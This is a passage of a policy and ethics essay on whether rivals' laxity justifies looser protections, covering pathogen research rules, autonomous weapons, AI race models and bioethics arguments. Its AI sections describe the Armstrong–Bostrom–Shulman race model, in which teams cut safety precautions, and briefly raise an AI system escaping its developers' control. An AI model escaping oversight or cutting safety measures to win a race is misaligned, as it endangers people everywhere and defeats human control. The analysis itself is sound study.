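Much of the policy has yet to take effect. One part gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, a deadline that passed in November, but another gives them 180, which would run to January 2027. The government also had 120 days to list institutions and people of concern. Neither the guidance nor the list seems to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, affected research stays paused, according to the NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The NIH has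 moved faster on another part of the order, the screening of purchases of synthetic genetic material. From July 2027, federally funded scientists must buy such material from suppliers that follow the new screening policy, according to *Immediate*, a Harvard Medical School bulletin for researchers.

科技导报, a Chinese science journal, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The ban on dangerous experiments is a substantive limit, but making a safe project wait more than a year for officials to write instructions is a procedural burden.

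SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules worried that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, thought it could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned in a statement that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. But Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy was a step towards getting other countries to meet American standards.

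The case for refusing to match a rival's lax rules is stronger for biological weapons research than for most medical research. An epidemic that began in a careless foreign laboratory would be an extreme example of *s*, the loss that a rival's lax rules inflict on others. Loosening American rules would not reduce that loss, and would add another country where such an accident could happen.

Withdrawing money may not make foreign laboratories safer. China can pay for its own research, and an American agency that stops funding a laboratory can no longer set conditions there. The policy gives laboratories in most countries a reason to improve, because they can still qualify for grants if they meet American standards, but Chinese laboratories stay ineligible however careful they become.

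## Autonomous weapons and advanced AI

Like the American rules on dangerous pathogens, limits on autonomous weapons and on the most capable AI systems protect people outside the laboratory. People who want to loosen those limits, or never adopt them, often point to a less careful rival. The four premises still apply, but here the protections limit what machines may do and how fast companies may build them.

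### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2016 Robert Work, the deputy US defence secretary, warned that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. The previous year, he had argued that authoritarian governments would be drawn to full automation because they distrust their own people.

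In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, President Trump wrote that competitors were using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", while "undue bureaucracy" had slowed American forces. He gave no examples.

American policy has never banned fully autonomous weapons. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that the weapons be rigorously tested and that the people who command and operate them be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this judgement can consist of deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control it by hand. The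 primer also reports that some defence leaders think the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the revised version every year. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may already have changed. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how Hegseth would reduce the danger if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

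Senators from both parties want firmer limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would also forbid the military to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, though the bill does not spell out what human judgement means in planning an attack. Meanwhile, Pentagon officials have set deadlines for organising the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth proposed in October, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

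Premise 1 is hard to judge. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would count. The American directive is more concrete about testing, but it also gives commanders a lot of discretion.

Premise 2 is stronger here than in most medical cases. A machine can react faster than a person, and a drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Soldiers with slower weapons may die. But an unreliable weapon can also harm the state that fields it. In 2003, during the Iraq war, largely automatic American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen on their own side. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security, uses the shootdowns as a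 warning in his book *Army of None*.

As with the FDA's rule on two animal species, much depends on whether the tests find important faults. If they do, a state that skips them gets its weapons sooner but has less reason to trust those weapons. Premise 3 would then hold for the paperwork around the tests but be doubtful for the tests themselves.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Before a conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. Early in the conference week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

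Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how that proposal was weakened. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty. As the last session ran into the early hours of 21 November, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" this instrument and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three states had only a promise to "elaborate" one.

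They have until 2028 to do it. Activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia.

If the activists are right, the United States is helping to prevent a shared limit and cannot fairly cite the lack of one as its reason for loosening its own. Its best reply is that a treaty would bind only honest states. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and broke it, and a ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to verify, because the same drone can attack with or without an operator's approval, depending on its software.

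Cheating is a real problem, but some limits survive without inspections. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and no army is known to have used them widely since. But armies had less to gain from blinding lasers than from autonomous drones, so the precedent is only mildly encouraging.

### "It will simply benefit China"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China". He was relying on premises 1 and 2, since he assumed that Chinese developers would not pause and would gain by continuing.

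The Trump administration made competition the basis of federal AI policy in July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan told agencies to find and remove rules that hold back AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend federal money. It also called for more research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government tests of the most advanced models. The administration evidently thought that some safety work would help the country win.

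The European Union has delayed some of its AI rules. Its AI Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit, to manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. The European Commission defended the change partly as a way to help European companies compete, and also argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

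If the standards were late, enforcing the duties on time would have placed a procedural burden on companies by leaving them unsure what they had to do. But the delay leaves applicants without a substantive protection if a faulty program rejects them in the meantime. European companies also worry mostly about American competitors, so China's rules were only part of the argument.

The objection that "China will do it anyway" omits China's own AI regulations. China adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic images and voices in 2023. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content, and services that could sway public opinion have needed a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material. The United States had no comparable federal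 requirements when China adopted its rules for public chatbots.

Much of this regulation serves censorship. The 2023 measures require output to reflect "core socialist values". They exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would do little to stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model. Premise 1 is false for Chinese chatbots offered to the public but may be true for the research Schmidt had in mind.

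### What Trump and Xi said

The United States and China held several talks on AI in 2026. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). But they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

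They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that both leaders wanted some basic guardrails. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

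Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The scope is also unclear. In *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Faisal (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picks out one truck on its own may not count as a major action.

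Summit statements are easy to make, and Xi has an interest in making them because a country that is behind gains more from a general slowdown than the one in front. Still, the Chinese government was publicly asking for more control over AI while the American government resisted rules, which fits poorly with the idea that only America's rivals object to limits. Bessent presented the understanding on military AI as separate from the competition between the two countries, which suggests that he, at least, thought rivals could share a limit.

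### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed how a race to build AI can end in a disaster that none of the competitors wants.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of precaution *p* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *p* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters much more to winning than skimping on precautions.

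A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all take the same precautions. A team that cuts *p* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *p* − *p*(1 − *e*), or *pe*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by ε*pe*/µ. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to succeed, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *p* = µ/(*en*). If this value is above 1, every team takes full precautions.

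The probability of disaster is 1 − *p*. With µ = 1 the formula gives these results:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each sees a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by cutting precautions. The race is safer when rivals are less hostile to each other, because each can more easily accept losing to a careful competitor.

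Under the same assumptions, with two teams and µ = 1, a team with precautions *p* beats a rival that takes none with probability (1 − *p*)²/2. The team gains only if it wins and its AI succeeds, so its expected payoff is *p*(1 − *p*)²/2, which is highest at *p* = 1/3. If it copied its rival and chose *p* = 0, it would win half the time and cause a disaster every time it won.

This gives the competition argument more support than the two-state model did, because a rival's recklessness now changes a careful team's best choice. At full enmity, the team should cut its precautions from a half to a third of the full level. At half enmity, it should cut them from the full level to a third, because a reckless rival would certainly cause disaster if it won, which makes beating it more important. But matching the rival is never the best choice in the model, and even after the best response, disaster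 follows about 93% of the time. Both teams would be far better off with an agreement that each could trust.

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that more information about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so at full enmity a team with a lead of 0.3 takes precautions of 0.3.

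The pattern has exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making all teams' capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams that gamble are unlikely to win in a large field.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives everyone a payoff of zero in a disaster, so a disaster harms all competitors equally. This simplification limits how well the model applies to countries. It suits an AI that escapes human control, but a faulty autonomous weapon would mostly harm the people near it.

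### Whether to call it a race

Scharre argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that the greatest danger was the belief in a race, not any one country falling behind, because that belief could push every country to deploy unsafe systems. In 2021 he added that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense. He does not deny that countries compete, but he objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, which makes it seem sensible to skip tests in order to arrive first.

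Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They set out the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and reject the payoffs it assumes. In their view, racing raises the risk of disaster, its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and it makes rivals more likely to race. The last point matters most for premise 3, because a lead may not last if it provokes the other side to speed up.

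The strongest reply comes from people who also fear a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States needs a healthy lead over China so that it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous, because a close race would leave it no time for safety. Armstrong and his colleagues' result supports him when capabilities are public, because the leader then takes more precautions as its lead grows.

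But in the model that lead is in capability, and a team cannot create it by cutting the precautions it is supposed to make possible. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a reason to invest in chips, talent and security, and perhaps to restrict what rivals can buy, but a bad reason to drop safety tests. American biotechnology is in a similar position, since much of what it lacks is money and people.

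Other models differ on whether fear of a shared disaster can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors who see coming second as an unlimited loss keep racing however large the catastrophe would be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms that share the risk of disaster can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Much of the dispute depends on how bad losing would be. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be as terrible as human extinction will race in nearly any model, while someone who thinks it would mean lost profits and influence should stop at a much lower risk of disaster.

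Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Both this and the finding that ignorance is safest can be right, though they seem to conflict. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and never make a deal, so knowledge only helps them decide when to gamble. But firms trying to hold back together need to see whether they are both doing so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the common worry that a race breeds secrecy, which is therefore most serious for anyone who hopes for an agreement.

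### How far the comparison with human experiments goes

Ordinary high-risk AI systems offer the closest parallel to human experiments. An employer that uses an untested program to sort job applications is in effect experimenting on the applicants, who usually have not agreed to it and may not know. The employer saves money while the applicants bear the program's errors, much as the gains and risks of a drug trial with loosened rules fall on different people.

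Consent has no such role in war, because armies do not ask enemy soldiers or nearby civilians for permission to attack, with or without machines. The law of war instead requires them to aim at military targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians. The requirement of human judgement exists so that a person decides whether an attack meets those rules and can answer for it. The Nuremberg Code alone therefore cannot justify a ban on autonomous weapons.

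Supporters of these weapons also have a moral argument that has no counterpart in medicine. In 2021 Work, by then vice-chair of a US commission on AI, said the country had a moral duty to find out whether autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people. If they did, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. Finding out requires testing, so this argument does not support testing less.

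Advanced AI differs from human and genetic experiments most in how far the harm could spread. Mei's death in Shanghai was a catastrophe for one family, but it did not physically endanger patients in Philadelphia. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm people in every country, including countries with strict rules and countries with no AI industry. None of these people would have consented to the risk, and an ethics committee would have no way to ask them.

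A state therefore has a direct interest in the safety of its rival's laboratories, as it does with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It may benefit from sharing its best safety methods with the rival, which would make little sense if they were competing only for market share.

That danger is much harder to estimate than the risks of a drug trial. Regulators can count injuries in earlier studies and look at liver damage in monkeys, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is. People who think the risk is tiny mainly see the advantage of going first, while those who think it is large fear a faster rival chiefly because it may cause an accident.

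## Whether a rival's conduct can justify weaker protections

Suppose a rival is less careful, gains by it, and would lose that gain if other countries loosened their rules too. Premise 4 adds that the gain is worth what a country gives up by loosening its rules. This is a moral claim, so counting trials or papers cannot settle it, and some thoughtful people have defended similar claims.

### Lives lost to delay

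In August 2015, a few months after Chinese scientists published the first attempt to edit human embryos, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way" in *The moral imperative for bioethics*. He wrote that humanity lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to disease and early death in 2010, about a third of what people might have had. The loss per person, adjusted for age, had fallen by 35% over two decades, and he thought research could reduce it further. Delaying one effective treatment for a year could therefore mean death or disability for millions. Pinker also saw no point in pausing to consider distant consequences, since predictions about technology more than a few years ahead are usually wrong.

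The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues in the Oxford Martin School's *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?* that if a disease kills 100,000 people a year, each year's delay to the cure means 100,000 lives lost, and "we just cannot see whose lives". He holds that whoever causes the delay is responsible for those deaths.

Pinker asked for less than his slogan suggests. He wrote that individuals must be protected from identifiable harm and that existing safeguards for safety and consent were ample. He objected to red tape, moratoria and appeals to vague ideas such as "dignity". Fernandez Lynch (2015), in *Pinker on the Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, called his wording too broad but did not think he opposed ethics committees. She liked his suggestion to reverse the default and let scientists go ahead unless someone had a strong reason to worry. Sokol, who had sat on the British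 defence ministry's research ethics committee, found Pinker's demand surprising in *The Moral Imperative for Bioethics* but thought many scientists would share it.

Savulescu goes further and objects to some consent rules themselves. A badly injured patient may need a drug within hours and could die in the time it takes to get a signature. That is a good argument against a substantive limit. But the FDA has allowed some emergency trials without prior consent since 1996, on conditions that include a prospect of benefit for the patients enrolled. The reason for the exception was the patients' own interest, so it would hold even without competition from other countries.

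Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so the expected harm from delaying any one of them is a fraction of the 100,000. Pinker conceded that ignorance of the future "cuts both ways", and his examples include cancer cures that proved disappointing.

The more certain a rival is to develop a cure first, the weaker the argument that strict research rules cause deaths by delaying cures. Suppose a cure will take ten years under strict rules, and a less careful country will have it in eight. If that country sells the drug abroad, patients everywhere will wait about eight years whether or not the strict country loosens its rules. Loosening them would win the strict country patents and jobs but save hardly anyone.

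There are exceptions. Two teams may find a cure that one would miss, and the rival may refuse to sell a cure it finds, much as China stopped exporting research monkeys in 2020. Those are reasons to have a strong research industry at home. They are also reasons to expose participants to more risk only if premise 3 holds, and it has held up poorly so far.

### Worse rules abroad, and the duty to protect citizens

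A subtler argument for loosening the rules is that doing so could benefit participants. If trials move to countries with weak protections, more people will be enrolled under bad rules, and a modest relaxation at home might keep those trials under a regulator that can stop them.

Loosening rules to keep trials from moving abroad prevents injuries only if enough trials would otherwise leave. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 100 trials causes two serious injuries under strict rules, three under slightly looser ones and six abroad. If ten trials leave, strict rules produce 90 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 240 injuries. Looser rules that kept every trial at home would produce 300, because people in the other 90 trials would also face a higher risk. Looser rules would cause fewer injuries only if more than a quarter of the trials would otherwise leave. In general, a looser rule applies to every trial,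 but its benefit comes only from the few that would have moved. Most of the growth in Chinese trials comes from Chinese firms, which would not have run them in the United States anyway.

Another argument for weaker protections is national security. A government owes more to its own citizens than to strangers, and protecting them is its main purpose. Democracies have conscripted young men and sent them to die in war. If a state may do that, it seems odd to say that it may never leave a little information off a volunteer's consent form for the country's safety.

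The comparison with conscription is harder to answer than the appeal to lives lost, and citing the Declaration of Helsinki doesn't answer it, since the question is whether the Declaration is right. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because legislatures vote for conscription openly, usually for a war that is under way or close, and the burden falls on a whole age group. Loosened research rules have tended to operate in secret and put the burden on selected people. The CIA drugged strangers in secret, and the doctors who injected plutonium chose hospital patients. People in experiments are also citizens, and the state owes them the same protection as everyone else.

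### Progress as an optional goal

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic argument against using participants for collective gain in a 1969 essay on human experiments. According to the Washington Examiner's *Stem Cells and Torture*, Jonas answered the claim that society "cannot afford" to forgo lifesaving research by saying that "of course" it can. Societies have always lost members to disease, and they can still flourish if diseases go on killing at the usual rate. He concluded that medical progress is "an optional goal" that "has nothing sacred about it".

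Jonas's position sounds callous to someone dying of a treatable disease. He did not deny that such a death is terrible, but he distinguished what an individual desperately needs from what a society may demand of its other members to meet that need. Nobody wrongs the patient by refusing to experiment on a stranger without consent, but carrying out the experiment would wrong the stranger. Savulescu would reject this distinction because he holds whoever causes a delay responsible for the deaths that result. Much of the dispute over premise 4 is about whether the distinction holds.

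Jonas's position allows a great deal of research, and he thought that averting a calamity, such as a raging epidemic, could justify means that the pursuit of ordinary improvements could not. He also wanted scientists to volunteer first, since they best understand the risk and care most about the result.

In *Threats to the Common Good*, London (2003) distinguishes two conceptions of the common good that a society might appeal to when it cites biological or chemical attack as a reason for riskier research. On the first, the common good belongs to the community as a whole, like the health of a body, and the community may sacrifice a part to save the rest. On the second, it consists of basic interests that each member has, such as staying alive and being able to pursue a life of one's own. London argues that only the second should set the limits of research. A vaccine against a weaponised germ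 serves interests that the volunteers share with everyone else. A larger national share of the drug market serves those interests only remotely, if at all, so commercial competition is a much weaker reason for riskier research than a physical threat.

### Whether a broken rule still binds

A rival's breach of a rule is sometimes a good reason to stop following it. Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, reserved the right to retaliate in kind. They had made the promise to one another and treated a breach as releasing them from it. Fishing quotas work similarly, because one fleet's restraint is pointless if the others deplete the stock.

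Rules on the treatment of prisoners of war are different. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners, so a state may not mistreat them because the enemy mistreats its own captives. The state owes this duty to the prisoner, who has done nothing to cancel it. Consent requirements and limits on risk work the same way. When a hospital in Shanghai ignores its own rules, a hospital patient in Philadelphia has not agreed to give up any protection.

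Equally, a rule that protects nobody should go, however strictly rivals keep it. In the two-state model, too, a rival's laxity doesn't change whether a self-interested state gains by loosening its rules. Other rules are harder to judge because their value depends partly on how much they set back research. A country may reasonably think that a strict limit on laboratory research with embryos, for example, was worth a small setback to its science but isn't worth a large one. Competition can make the setback larger, and if the rule was only ever a compromise, reopening it is fair. This reasoning doesn't apply to consent, which was never a compromise of that kind.

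### "If we don't, someone else will"

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health. An older colleague offers to find him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams argues that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, must obviously tell George to accept.

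Williams thought that answer wrong and traced it to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, it makes no difference whether George or someone else builds the weapons. Williams replied that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as just one more factor in a calculation largely determined by other people's plans.

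Williams thought that results sometimes count. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting one of the 20, and otherwise soldiers will shoot them all. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right there, though not obviously. A defender of looser research rules could say that medicine is more like Jim's case, since lives are at stake. But the captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, whereas a volunteer injured under relaxed rules would otherwise have gone home healthy.

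George's case also differs from a country's in a way that weakens the argument for loosening. There is only one job, so George keeps the zealot out by taking it. A country that drops its limits doesn't replace its rival, so both run dangerous experiments and there are two sets of victims. The argument that "someone else will" applies only when a single project would otherwise move abroad, as when a start-up is choosing between Boston and Shanghai for its first trial.

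In a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. He observed that a contract killer or a gas chamber attendant could use the same excuse, because someone can always be found to do such work. Yet he was sympathetic to judging acts by their results, and on that basis the excuse is hard to refute. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes the same difficulty. If only results matter and one act changes nothing, there seems to be nothing wrong with it, even when many such acts together do great harm.

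Glover thought that asking "what if everyone did that?" didn't help. If the question includes the fact that others would do the work anyway, it gives the same answer as before. If it leaves out how others will behave, it can give disastrous advice. For example, a state in a balance of nuclear threats might conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed. Glover's argument therefore doesn't support the view that a rival's conduct never matters.

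Glover put more trust in the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something useful instead, influence colleagues, and criticise the work without hypocrisy. Countries get similar benefits. In 1990 Britain and the United States could press Gorbachev to close his germ-weapons programme because they had closed theirs. Glover also described spirals, in which each act makes the next more likely, as when people sell a falling currency and so make it fall further. China's new rules on selling cell therapies, which resemble Japan's, may be an early step in such a spiral.

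One of Glover's examples applies to rules that countries loosen gradually. A hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Their consciences trouble them, so next time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for his share of the harm. Small relaxations of safety testing could add up in the same way.

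*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover's essay, records one student's doubt that a minute share of harm makes an act wrong. The teacher who wrote the notes thought Glover had also overlooked fairness, since enjoying the benefits of a demanding rule while leaving others to follow it can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. A country does something similar when it exploits the public trust that more careful countries have earned.

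Glover strongly criticized people who refuse to act in order to keep their own hands clean, because others may suffer as a result. That is a fair warning to governments, since a minister's integrity is not worth patients' lives. Williams's argument for integrity is about persons and is harder to apply to states. Even without it, there is a simpler objection to loosening protections, which is that doing so adds to the rival's victims and seldom spares any of them.

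### Supreme emergency

The philosopher Michael Walzer, in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, accepted that a state might sometimes break even the rule against attacking civilians. His example was Britain, which bombed German cities when it stood nearly alone against a Nazi victory. He did not excuse the later raids, when that danger had passed. Coleman, in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, lists the conditions: the state is a victim of aggression, it is about to lose the war, and defeat would bring extreme and widespread violations of human rights.

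No race over drugs, stem cells or monkey research comes close to this. These races involve no attack, and losing patents is not a catastrophe of that kind.

The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb came closest to justifying weaker protections. But the plutonium injections continued for two years after Germany surrendered, and volunteers could have served the purpose just as well. American troops in the Gulf in 1990 faced a horrifying weapon and an imminent battle, but their side was not about to lose. MKULTRA began during the Korean War, and its tests on strangers continued for ten years after the war ended.

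Advanced AI is the best modern candidate for an emergency that could excuse weaker protections, because some people expect losing control of it to threaten everyone. But an emergency can excuse only what would help avert the disaster. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model of an AI race, copying a reckless rival is never the best choice.

Research takes years, so a government that waits until defeat is imminent has waited too long to develop a vaccine or an antidote. A critic could say these conditions are therefore useless for research. But if a danger is years off, a government has reason to start early and time to recruit volunteers, test on animals and publish the rules. Only a sudden threat could excuse skipping consent.

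Another difficulty, which Jeremy Waldron raises in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, is whether a country's enemies could use the exemption too. If fear of China's military biology excuses American experiments, China can excuse its own by citing fear of DARPA.

### Who decides that the stricter rule is better

The argument so far has assumed that stricter rules are better, but that may not always be true. In 1997 two American doctors, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, attacked trials in poor countries of short drug courses meant to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Some of the women received a placebo, which would have been unacceptable in the United States, where an effective long course was standard. But the long course cost far more than those countries could spend, and researchers wanted to know whether a cheap short course was better than nothing. Edward Mbidde, who chaired a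 Ugandan committee on AIDS research, defended his country's work as Ugandans studying Ugandans for the good of Ugandans. In 1998 a placebo trial in Thailand showed that a short course halved transmission.

Some babies in the placebo groups caught HIV that treatment might have prevented, which is a grave objection to the trials. But the trials' defenders cared about participants, and they had a better claim to speak for Ugandan patients than critics in Washington did. Calling the American standard "higher" doesn't settle whether the trials were justified.

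The ethics of embryo research are even less settled. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* (Wiley, Cheek and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 223 English-language publications and found that 34% endorsed editing embryos in at least some circumstances, 13.5% rejected it and the rest took no side. Of these publications, 104 had lead authors in the United States and seven had lead authors in China, so even this divided literature mostly reflects debate within one part of the world. Germany, Israel and China have reached different views on the status of an embryo, and none of them is obviously acting in bad faith.

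The charge of imperialism is much weaker against rules requiring consent and honest disclosure. He Jiankui broke Chinese rules, and Chinese parents complained about what the Shanghai team had hidden from them. Sometimes the local standard is the stricter one. Schroeder and colleagues describe a 2010 *Nature* study of the genomes of the San people of southern Africa, in which researchers ignored the community's own system for approving research. They also report that foreign scientists have told Kenyan ethics committees that local approval was unnecessary because a committee at home had already approved the study.

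A country that keeps a strict rule at home does not impose it on anyone else. The charge of imposing rules is stronger against countries that try to make others follow theirs.

### Cheaper responses than loosening

A government can respond to a rival without weakening protections. The obvious first step is to cut procedural burdens, which Pinker and many of his critics support. This clearly speeds up review, as it did when China cleared its queue of trial applications. It is less certain that it also changes where research is done, since insurance reform seems to explain more of China's growth in cancer trials, and Operation TrialBlazer is too recent to have produced results.

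The European Union's research programme does not fund heritable editing, apart from some cancer treatments, or work that every member state forbids, wherever the scientists do it. Since August 2018 its main fund has also required projects in poor countries to follow the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, which has 23 short articles on fairness, respect, care and honesty. A second funder, which pays for trials on diseases of poverty in Africa, adopted the code in the same month. By September 2020 researchers were applying it in more than 40 countries, which Schroeder and colleagues call a "stunning success".

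They helped to write the code, and the figure measures its uptake, not whether anyone behaved better. But the code addresses real failings, which they drew from 28 cases. In one, an American university developed a genetically modified banana to supply Ugandans with vitamin A, although Uganda already grew bananas richer in the relevant nutrient. A rule requiring researchers to consult local people first would plausibly have saved the money spent on that project.

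Funding rules apply only to work the funder pays for. American stem cell scientists got around Bush's restrictions with state grants and private gifts, and ending American support for risky pathogen research in China leaves China free to pay for it. Criminal law can reach further, but it is clumsy. German scientists feared prosecution for working with foreign colleagues on embryonic stem cells that they could not legally use at home, until 2008, when parliament limited the penalties to work inside Germany.

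In The Hastings Center's *Transcending Borders in the Ethical Oversight of Human Genome Editing*, Daphne Martschenko and Ayesha Rasheed propose banning offenders, and colleagues who knowingly helped them, from leading journals and slowing their access to shared genetic data. They reason that scientists need prestigious papers to build a career. The need to publish has pushed Chinese primate laboratories towards proper ethical review. But Martschenko and Rasheed offer no evidence that bans work, and the record of enforcement is poor.

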